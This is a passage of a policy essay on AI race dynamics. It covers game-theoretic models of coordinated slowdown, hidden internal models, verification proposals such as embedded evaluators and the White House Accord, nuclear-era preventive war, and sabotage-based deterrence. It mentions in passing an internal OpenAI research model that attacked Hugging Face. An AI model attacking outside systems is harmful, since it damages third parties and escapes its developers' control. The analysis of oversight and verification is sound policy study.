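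Company staff could privately record how far ahead they think each rival is, and an outside body could later compare those guesses with the truth. Researchers could then see whether companies that thought they were behind shortened their safety testing. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their pretraining records, comparing their safety testing before and after publication might be informative. The comparison would have to allow for other changes. Racing can also make companies more secretive, so a link between secrecy and haste wouldn't show which caused the other.

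The cheapest test would be to repeat the experiment with people, randomly assigning pairs to see each other's progress every round, only after a delay, or not at all. To reliably detect an effect of a third of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 140 pairs in each group, at least twice as many as in any group of the original study. Another version could show players how careful their rival was being but not how far ahead the rival was, which would help separate the effect of disclosing safety work from that of disclosing capabilities.

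## Whether rivals can slow down together when their best models are hidden

If making AI safe takes years, no single company's lead is long enough to finish the work before rivals catch up, and developers would have to slow down together. During 2026 many people inside the AI companies asked for a joint slowdown. An agreement only works if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it, and a company that hides its best model also hides whether it has slowed down.

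### The calls for pacing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models mathematically why slowing down together is difficult.

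In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra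 year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists, Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. One speed limit would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a better one.

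Some people doubt the motives behind these calls. Critics of government intervention say it could mainly protect the companies already in front. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, saying that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". These doubts matter because a company that thinks the danger is hype has no reason to stop when its rivals do.

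### If rivals hear about a stop late

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that develop AI at the same fixed speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Each company's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either is still developing, a disaster could end both companies' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger ends, and they keep earning from what they have built.

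If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the disaster rate catches up with the rate at which further progress raises a company's own profit. Beyond that point, a company whose rival had stopped would want to stop too, so either company can stop there and count on the other to follow at once.

When news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the company that stopped loses ground in the meantime and is still exposed to whatever its rival does. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because neither company gains by stopping while the other carries on. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, so an endless race is possible but not certain.

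Fudenberg and Koh work through an example, which is easiest to read with a year as the unit of time. The disaster rate during development is 1 a year, or a 63% chance over a year. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25%, and companies discount future profit at 10%. An endless race is then an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average:

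(disaster rate − own gain + loss to rival) ÷ (discount rate × own gain) = (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 15

Even with the disaster rate cut to 0.51, the limit is still about five years. With numbers like these, a delay of a few months would make the companies run somewhat past the point where they should have stopped, but it wouldn't keep a race going. That overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, because a company that outlasts its rival gains only some extra profit before the news arrives.

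The result changes when companies don't trust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. The table shows what each plan is worth to a company, in years of its current profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and the numbers above.

| Plan | News takes 3 years | News takes 1 year | News takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
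| Stop first and hope the rival follows when it hears | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Stop on an agreed day | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Agree on a day, but keep going until there is proof that the rival stopped | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.75 |

If news takes three years to arrive, each company does better by stopping on the agreed day than by waiting for proof that its rivals have stopped, so the companies can keep their agreement. If it takes one year, waiting is less harmful and each company prefers it, so nobody stops on the agreed day. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so the only equilibrium is an endless race. In this case, faster news rules out an agreement that slower news would allow.

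With a six-month delay in news, stopping first is slightly better than racing, so an endless race is no longer certain. But even if both companies are willing to stop, the probability that they race forever could be as high as 90%. With instant news, the maximum would be 30%.

In the same example, faster news can break up an agreement only if each company thinks there is a roughly 7% to 12% chance that the other is willing to stop. If each thinks the chance is 50%, and news takes six months, two willing companies have less than a 1% chance of racing forever. Better information therefore usually helps, but it can do harm when companies think their rivals almost certainly won't stop.

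### If a rival's capability shows only at release

Real companies can slow down and speed up again, so each can threaten to resume the race if the other cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this. Each company chooses any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible only if the best model in use gets ahead of safety research. Pacing means both companies keep exactly level with safety research.

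Even when each company can see the other's progress, the same level of danger can have two equilibria, one where both race and one where both pace. In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead can race immediately or slow down while its rival catches up. If the rival will race after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival will pace after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down.

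The paper then adds a deployment lag *L*. A company releases each model a time *L* after building it, and only then does its rival see the model's capability. The result, Proposition 4, uses these quantities:

- *α* and *β* are the rates at which a company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and *r* is the discount rate.
- *λ*eff, the effective hazard, is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the safety line worth what it is actually worth. *λ*max is the highest that the disaster rate can go.
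- P = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) is the value of pacing forever, relative to current profit.
- B(*L*) is the value of cheating: racing against a rival that paces for a time *L*, finds out, and then races forever.

For every lag above zero, both companies racing is an equilibrium. Whether both pacing is also an equilibrium depends on the danger:

- If *λ*eff < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), it never is, however short the lag.
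- If *λ*eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and *λ*max < (1 − *g*)*α*, it is an equilibrium if and only if *L* ≤ *L**, where *L** ≥ 0 is the only finite lag at which B(*L**) = P.
- If *λ*eff ≥ (1 − *g*)*α*, it is an equilibrium at every lag.

These results apply when companies don't randomise their plans. Racing is always an equilibrium because the danger depends on the most capable model, so a company that slows down alone doesn't make anyone safer. In the middle case, fear of setting off a race stops both companies from cheating, but a longer lag weakens this deterrent because a cheater gets further before its rival responds.

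Suppose safety advances at 0.4 a year and companies release models half a year after building them. An honest company, which keeps pace with safety, then has an internal model 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 ahead of its released one. A company that secretly goes at full speed gains 0.6 a year on its honest rival, so it leads by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by the time the rival can see anything. The rival can then speed up too, but it never closes the gap because both companies now move at the same speed.

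Whether the lead is worth the risk depends on the other numbers. Take *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3, *r* = 0.3 and a constant disaster rate above the safety line. A lead of 0.3 raises the cheat's profit by about 9% for as long as the race lasts. Pacing is worth 4.55 years of current profit, and the formulas give the longest lag at which it can survive:

| Chance of disaster in a year above the safety line | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
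|---|---|
| Under 11% | None |
| 12% | 3 months |
| 13% | 6 months |
| 18% | 2 years and 4 months |
| 26% or more | Any lag |

At 12%, the longest lag the companies could tolerate is slightly shorter than the fifteen weeks between the first internal use of Claude Mythos and the release of Fable. With a lag of half a year, cheating would be worth 4.73 and keeping the agreement 4.55.

In this example, removing a six-month lag would save the agreement only if the danger were between about 11% and 13% a year. Below that range, the companies would race even without the lag, and above it, they could keep the agreement despite the lag. The range depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. If *β* is 0.45 instead of 0.3, the range is lower and wider, from about 3% to 6.5%.

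These percentages are the companies' own estimates of the chance of a disaster. Two companies that disagree about the danger might not both be in the range where pacing works. The model also includes only the companies' own lost profits, so companies that cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier.

### Hidden models that are already at work

Proposition 4 assumes that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger until its release, but companies use internal models for research long before then. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was about this kind of use. Internal models can also do damage, as the OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face did.

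Using hidden models for research makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a cheater's unreleased models let it work at 1.5 times the old top speed. In half a year it would gain 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.4) = 0.55 years of progress, measured at the old top speed, on an honest rival. That is almost twice the lead in the earlier example. It would also keep pulling ahead after the rival found out, unless the rival got the same boost from its own models.

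Counting the danger of hidden models makes cheating less attractive. A company that cheats would be exposed to that danger for an extra half year, which adds about a 6% chance of losing everything if the yearly chance of disaster is 12%. If an honest company's hidden models were safe, cheating would be worth at most 4.44 instead of 4.73, and keeping the agreement would again be the better choice.

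The balance depends on what a company believes. Managers can measure how much an internal model speeds up their research, but they have to guess how likely it is to cause a disaster. A company that doubts the danger would notice the faster research and ignore the risk, so Proposition 4 probably makes pacing look easier for such a company than it is.

The model also assumes, optimistically, that rivals always see a company's hidden capability after a fixed lag *L*. A real company could keep its best model internal permanently, as some insiders want, or release a weaker one on a schedule that looks like pacing. Its rivals would then never see the capability that matters, and the agreement could hold only if the danger were high enough to deter cheating by itself.

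### What each proposal would reveal

An agreement to slow down requires rivals to know how capable each company's best internal model is, or at least how fast it is improving. They don't need to use these models or know how anyone built them. The main proposals differ in how much else they reveal.

| Proposal | Who learns the level | Who learns the method | What followers gain | How cheating could be caught |
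|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, and others if the company lets them publish | The evaluators, in confidence | An idea of the leader's speed | Evaluators see training and research as staff do |
| White House Accord | The company's auditors and a committee of its board | Auditors, as far as their checks require | Almost nothing | Auditors report failures to that committee |
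| Patel's 90-day rule | Everyone, after release | Nobody directly, though users pick up clues | A product to use and distil | Someone inside must see which models do the research |
| Internal model transparency | Researchers at competing companies | Nobody directly, though researchers pick up more clues | The leader's best research tool | Inspectors check that competitors get the model that staff use |

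Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei said in November that they had begun work. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether the finished model does what its developers intend and whether the training process produces models that do. METR had published a pilot assessment in May of the risks from AI agents that companies were using internally in February and March.

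*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lists embedded evaluators as one way for a company to reveal its progress before release. If evaluators reported every month, rivals would learn of that progress after a month instead of half a year. A company that cheated by going at full speed would then gain only about 0.05 before rivals found out, instead of 0.3.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed that evaluators can publish a company's speed while protecting its method, but the estimate was imprecise, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If evaluators can be wrong by a factor of about one and a half, they might not be able to tell a company moving at 0.6 from one keeping to the agreed 0.4. The faster company would gain 0.1 in half a year without clearly breaking the agreement. The model's punishment, racing forever after any departure, would also be dangerous with such imprecise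 measurements, because overestimating an honest company's speed could set off a race.

METR's access to Anthropic also lets rivals see whether the company is speeding up, but doesn't let Anthropic see whether they are. This removes much of Anthropic's temptation to cheat and may persuade the others that it would really stop, but it doesn't reduce the rivals' temptation to cheat. Amodei therefore wants governments to require evaluators at the other leading companies. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, though those supervisors work for a public authority, while METR's access depends on the company's consent.

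On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including during training. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

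The Accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation to press ahead and project optimism. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Its outside check has a different audience, though, and nothing in the four layers gives competitors information about how fast a company is moving. The Accord could therefore make each company safer without helping any of them trust the others. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could lead to shared reporting.

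Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also leaves open who counts as independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on an audit scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but the criticism is sound. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have little reason to rely on an auditor that the other company chose, paid and instructed.

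Patel wants to change the waiting period that Amodei proposed so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. Companies wouldn't have to release every model, and they could take the time they needed to build filters against misuse. The public version could be more restricted than the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had been on sale.

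Because Fable came out on 9 June, the rule would have kept Anthropic from using Mythos for AI research until 7 September, 195 days after internal use began. A law would also have to specify whether the waiting period pauses when regulators withdraw a model, as they did with Fable.

The rule would remove the hidden research advantage from the earlier example, because rivals could study a model for three months before it helped build anything. It would also slow progress directly, although companies might respond by making each new model a bigger improvement. But releasing a model wouldn't prove that a company was obeying, because a few employees could use a newer one for research without anyone outside knowing. Enforcing the rule would therefore take something like embedded evaluators with access to records of which models were used for which work.

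One proposal, internal model transparency, would require a company that starts using a model internally to offer it to researchers at competing companies. Rivals would learn how capable the model is by using it in their own work, where its performance is harder to fake than a score. They could also test its safety, and outside investigators such as METR might get the same access. The public would learn nothing unless the law required disclosure.

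Supporters of a law requiring AI companies to give competitors access to their best models think it would be easy to enforce, because inspectors would only need to confirm that the model a company offers is the one its own staff use. That is simpler than monitoring data centres or reading research notes. But a company could offer competitors a weakened copy, charge them so much that they barely use it, or call a model experimental and limit it to a small team. The law would also have to specify which companies are entitled to access. These problems may all be solvable, but most of the solutions require inspectors to know which models a company has, and a company breaking the law would hide that information.

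### Whether access helps laggards back into the race

Both Patel's rule and internal model transparency would help followers catch up, because they could use the leader's model in their research or distil it. Embedded evaluators mostly avoid this problem, because learning how fast the leader is moving gives a rival no tool and few clues about method.

Blocking released models from doing frontier AI research, as Patel suggests, would stop followers from using them for that research, but it would also hide the ability that matters most to an agreement about speed. Customers couldn't tell how good a model was at AI research, and a company with a modest-looking product might be making rapid progress in its research. Evaluators would have to test the model without the restriction and publish the results.

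Supporters of internal model transparency argue that if every competitor can use the best research model, building it no longer gives a company an advantage over its rivals, so each would prefer to let another company pay for it. They expect companies to spend less on automated research overall, which would slow progress even without a speed limit. This is plausible for spending meant only to get ahead of rivals, but less convincing for coding models, which companies would still build for their customers.

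*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a reason to worry less about a single laggard. In its pacing equilibrium, the company behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits at the safety line. If safety advances at 0.5 a year and the follower is 0.1 behind, it catches up in about ten weeks, and both then keep the same pace. Helping the follower doesn't add danger, because the danger depends only on the best model. It also shortens the time until neither company has a lead to protect.

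This holds only if the leader is willing to wait. When safety is far behind the best model, the leader in this equilibrium keeps racing, and a stronger follower gives it no reason to stop. The result is also limited to two companies. Real access would help every follower at once, so more companies would have to agree to slow down, and it would be more likely that one of them doesn't believe in the danger. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding competitors also usually made a disaster more likely. Access therefore looks safest when few companies can use it and they have already agreed on a pace. Offering it before an agreement would add competitors even if they never agreed.

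Foreign competitors are harder to include. If only American companies had to share their internal models, Chinese developers could keep automating their research while the Americans gave up part of their lead. Supporters of sharing think China might join an agreement because followers gain most from it. They also think each side would need to check only whether the other's companies offered the models they used internally. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China, and he expects verifying compliance to be difficult. Checking a model that a Chinese company offers would be feasible, but finding out whether the company had a better one would require the kind of access that Anthropic has given METR, and neither government has offered the other anything like it.

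## Misjudged strength and preventive attack between states

A company that overestimates its rival may spend too much or skip safety work, and a government that does so can also order an attack. States have often hidden their military strength and misjudged each other's, so there are historical cases to support both the view that hidden strength calms rivals and the view that it provokes them.

### Rivals who were not racing

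The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning Roosevelt of this. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year.

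In June 1942 German leaders decided against a large bomb project. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. A small research effort continued, but the Americans couldn't tell how small it was until late 1944, when an intelligence team in newly liberated Strasbourg read a German physicist's papers. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

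The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, and German openness could hardly have removed it, since Roosevelt would not have trusted an enemy's statement that it had no bomb project. But the German programme barely existed, and the Americans kept building their own bomb after they learned this.

They made a similar mistake in peacetime. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. A panel advising President Eisenhower soon warned that the United States was falling behind. The CIA and the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961, and thousands later in the 1960s. A force of several hundred could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

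In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, and the United States had about forty, according to the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war planning at RAND. The official American estimate that September was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far below the forecasts. Ellsberg thought the numbers also undermined what he had believed about Soviet aims, because a government planning to disarm the United States in a surprise attack would have built many more missiles while it had the chance.

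The error lasted because the Soviet Union was closed to outsiders and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated its strength. He claimed his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American spy planes photographed only part of the country, and their flights over it ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Satellite photographs then corrected the error.

In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead. This reassured Americans but also exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba a year later partly to make up for this weakness. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the gap had turned out to favour it.

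Announcing restraint doesn't always reassure a rival. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stock. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in 1972, had no inspections that might have changed their minds.

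### Israel's unconfirmed weapons

Israel is the best-known case of a state that may have calmed its neighbours by saying little. It built a reactor at Dimona with French help and probably had its first nuclear weapons by 1967. It has never confirmed having them or openly tested one, and its officials repeat that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. The historian Avner Cohen, who wrote *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), describes a private understanding reached in September 1969 between Nixon and Israeli prime minister Golda Meir, under which Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to give up its weapons.

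Supporters of this policy argue that an announcement would have forced Arab leaders to respond. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had publicly threatened a preventive war if Israel built a bomb. Because Israel never declared one, he and his successors could avoid choosing between war, an expensive nuclear programme and public humiliation. Egypt never built nuclear weapons, and it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981.

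Critics point out that Egypt had other reasons for restraint, including the cost, its limited industry and, from the 1970s, American aid. Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons despite Israel's silence, though Israel was not their only concern. Ambiguity also didn't prevent Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973, and some Israeli strategists have argued that an open arsenal would deter better. Cohen mainly objects that the policy stops Israelis from debating their own weapons.

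Israel's neighbours mostly believed by the 1970s that it had the bomb, so the later calm isn't evidence for keeping rivals ignorant. They were much less sure before 1967, and those years were more dangerous. In May 1967 Egyptian aircraft flew over Dimona, and Israeli leaders feared an attack on the reactor, which added to the pressure for the war that began in June. Like Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima, Israel's experience therefore supports avoiding public proof of a capability that rivals already suspect, but it gives little support for concealing how good the best AI model is.

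### Why uncertainty can lead to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would do better by making a deal. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is worth an average of 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 30.

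One reason two states might still fight is that each knows its own strength better than the other does. Suppose one state secretly has an 80% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100. After costs, it expects 60 from the war, so it rejects an even split that its rival thinks is fair. It could say how strong it is, but a weak state would say the same thing to get a better deal, so the rival has little reason to believe it.

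States can also fight when they agree about who is stronger, if one of them is gaining strength. Suppose both expect one of them to get a decisive weapon next year, which would let it take 90 of the 100. It might promise to keep to an even split, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it had the weapon. Its rival expects 10 if it waits and 30 if it fights now, so it launches a preventive attack.

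Debs and Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), pointed out that most sudden shifts in power come from weapons programmes that a state chooses to start. If rivals can see such a programme, the threat of attack should deter the state from starting it, and there is no war. If they can't, the state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal a finished weapon. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion.

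Suppose a powerful state would lose 100 if its rival got the weapon, but 30 if it launched an attack certain to prevent this. The rival would lose 10 by building the weapon and gain 40 by finishing it. An attack would hurt the rival equally whether or not it was building. If the powerful state can see everything the rival does, it will attack any programme, so the rival never starts one.

If it can see nothing, it attacks only when it thinks the chance that the rival is building is at least 30%. The rival builds only if its chance of being left alone is at least 25%. Neither can settle on a fixed plan, because the other would exploit it. In the equilibrium, the rival builds 30% of the time and the powerful state attacks 75% of the time:

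| | The powerful state attacks | The powerful state waits |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is building | 22.5% | 7.5%, and the rival gets the weapon |
| The rival is not building | 52.5% | 17.5% |

More than half the time, the powerful state attacks a rival that wasn't building. This happens more often when attacking costs less. If an attack cost 10 instead of 30, the rival would build only 10% of the time, but the powerful state would still attack 75% of the time, so 67.5% of the time it would attack a rival that wasn't building. Debs and Monteiro similarly found that more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that aren't arming.

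Real governments have only partial information about their rivals, and weapons take years to build. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that gets imperfect information about a rival's progress over time. The state has good reason to wait while the weapon seems distant, and attacks only when it believes the rival is close. It may start a needless war if it overestimates the rival's progress, or miss its chance to act if it underestimates it, as the United States would have done in 1949 if it had wanted to stop the first Soviet bomb.

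### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq as their main example. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had been much more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had thought. The inspectors dismantled the programme but left Iraq in 1998. In October 2002, with few sources inside the country, American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. President Bush argued that the United States couldn't wait for final proof, which might be a nuclear explosion.

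The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and they found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991, and their embarrassment probably contributed to their overestimating it in 2002.

Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had deliberately left some doubt about whether he had weapons of mass destruction. After his capture he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about looking weak to Iran than about how the United States would react. He wanted Iran to think he might have the weapons, but he couldn't keep the United States from thinking so too.

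The case does not fit the theory perfectly, because the United States could have kept checking. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March they had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. American leaders did not trust that result enough to wait for further inspections. They also had other motives, including fear of terrorism after the September 2001 attacks and hopes of changing the region's politics, so better intelligence might not have prevented the war.

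### Sabotage as a way to deter an AI race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

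This is close to the case in Debs and Monteiro's theory where states can see what their rivals are building. A state would not start a dangerous project, because it would expect its rivals to notice and stop it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can't reliably observe each other's progress, and that the proposal's supporters underestimate the difficulty. If he is right, states would be closer to the example in which one attacks on suspicion.

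Arnold's objection is strong. Satellites could count missiles, but they can't show what the models in a data centre can do. Chips and electricity indicate a state's capacity, but better methods can make up for some of a shortage, as DeepSeek showed when it matched o1 at mathematics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already hacked its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

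*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises related problems. The proposal doesn't make clear which developments would justify sabotage, and rivals might be unable to tell when a state had crossed the line. Sabotage also might not stop progress. If an attacker wrecked a data centre, for instance, copies of the weights could survive elsewhere. The essay still agrees with *Superintelligence Strategy* that states won't sit by while a rival builds such a system.

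Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone endorses them. They think additional measures could make those threats stabilising. The prediction is plausible, but a government that feels compelled to act may still not know what its rival is doing. Unless states can see more of each other's AI work, fear of a rival's lead could cause them to attack the wrong project.

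Leaders' beliefs about a rival's strength may matter more than its actual strength. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon, whose theory of war appears above, thinks that even a state with a large AI lead couldn't safely disarm a nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders might attack anyway if they believed a rival was about to become able to disarm them.

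Mueller lists three ways for a state to avoid a preventive attack. It can make its projects hard to hit, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals. Hiding a facility makes it harder to hit but undermines reassurance, because rivals can't inspect a site they can't find. Retaliation is difficult after a cyberattack or an assassination, because the victim may not know who did it.

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. More transparency would address Kreps's worry without the extra speed that Brundage fears, if states could be persuaded to allow it.

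### An attack on a harmless project, or a missed dangerous one

Suppose a government is watching 100 foreign AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous. Its intelligence agencies correctly flag 80% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 20% of the harmless ones. That produces 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so a flagged project has only a 31% chance of being dangerous. With the losses assumed in the earlier example, that is just enough to justify an attack. The government would attack 8 dangerous projects and 18 harmless ones, and miss the other 2 dangerous ones.

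If the government demanded stronger evidence, it might flag half of the dangerous projects and 5% of the harmless ones. It would then attack four or five harmless projects but miss five dangerous ones. Only better information can reduce both kinds of error. If inspections still detected 80% of dangerous projects but falsely flagged only 2% of harmless ones, the government would attack about two harmless projects and miss only two dangerous ones.

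Attacking a less dangerous project can also lead to a more dangerous one. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building with French help. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, concluded that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack but started a secret one afterwards. That programme surprised inspectors after the Gulf War. The bombing did force Iraq to use a slower method, so some people still think it gained valuable time.

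Bombing an AI data centre could similarly persuade a government to build the next one underground and in secret. The rival would then know less about it, and the government would have a stronger reason to hurry.

A country could also misjudge another's whole AI strategy. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American crash programme could repeat the mistake of overestimating a rival, as the United States did with Germany's atomic bomb programme, and provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat. But the United States also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb, which it did in 1949, and China would have good reason to hide a superintelligence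 project if it had one.

Withholding the best models probably makes both underestimates and overestimates more likely. A foreign government that judges American AI by its public products will tend to underestimate it. After a leak, the same government might assume that much more is still hidden, as American analysts seem to have done with Iraq.

### What players did in simulated AI races

Role-playing games offer some evidence about how these pressures might combine, though they can't predict what governments will do. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represented the United States, China and technology companies, all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. An independent interviewer asked the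 three senior facilitators which patterns had recurred across sessions.

Theft of model weights or secrets about how to build models was among the most common events. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, perhaps partly because of theft. Companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but give it less priority internally. Players usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down.

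The races often ended with an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. This gives some support to keeping a lead secret, because the losers attacked when they could see they were losing. The attacks look more like Fearon's problem of a rising state than a mistake about who was ahead. The facilitators came to believe that good outcomes usually required an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such an agreement would give the losing side less reason to fight.

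The evidence is limited because it comes from three people's recollections of games whose players weren't heads of government. The designers also wanted the game to make players aware of catastrophic risks, which could have encouraged dramatic endings. Nobody compared games in which players could see each other's progress with games in which they couldn't.

### The US–China channel

In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The governments didn't explain which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each would have to tell the other. The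 White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called it artificial intelligence in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

The US and China also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

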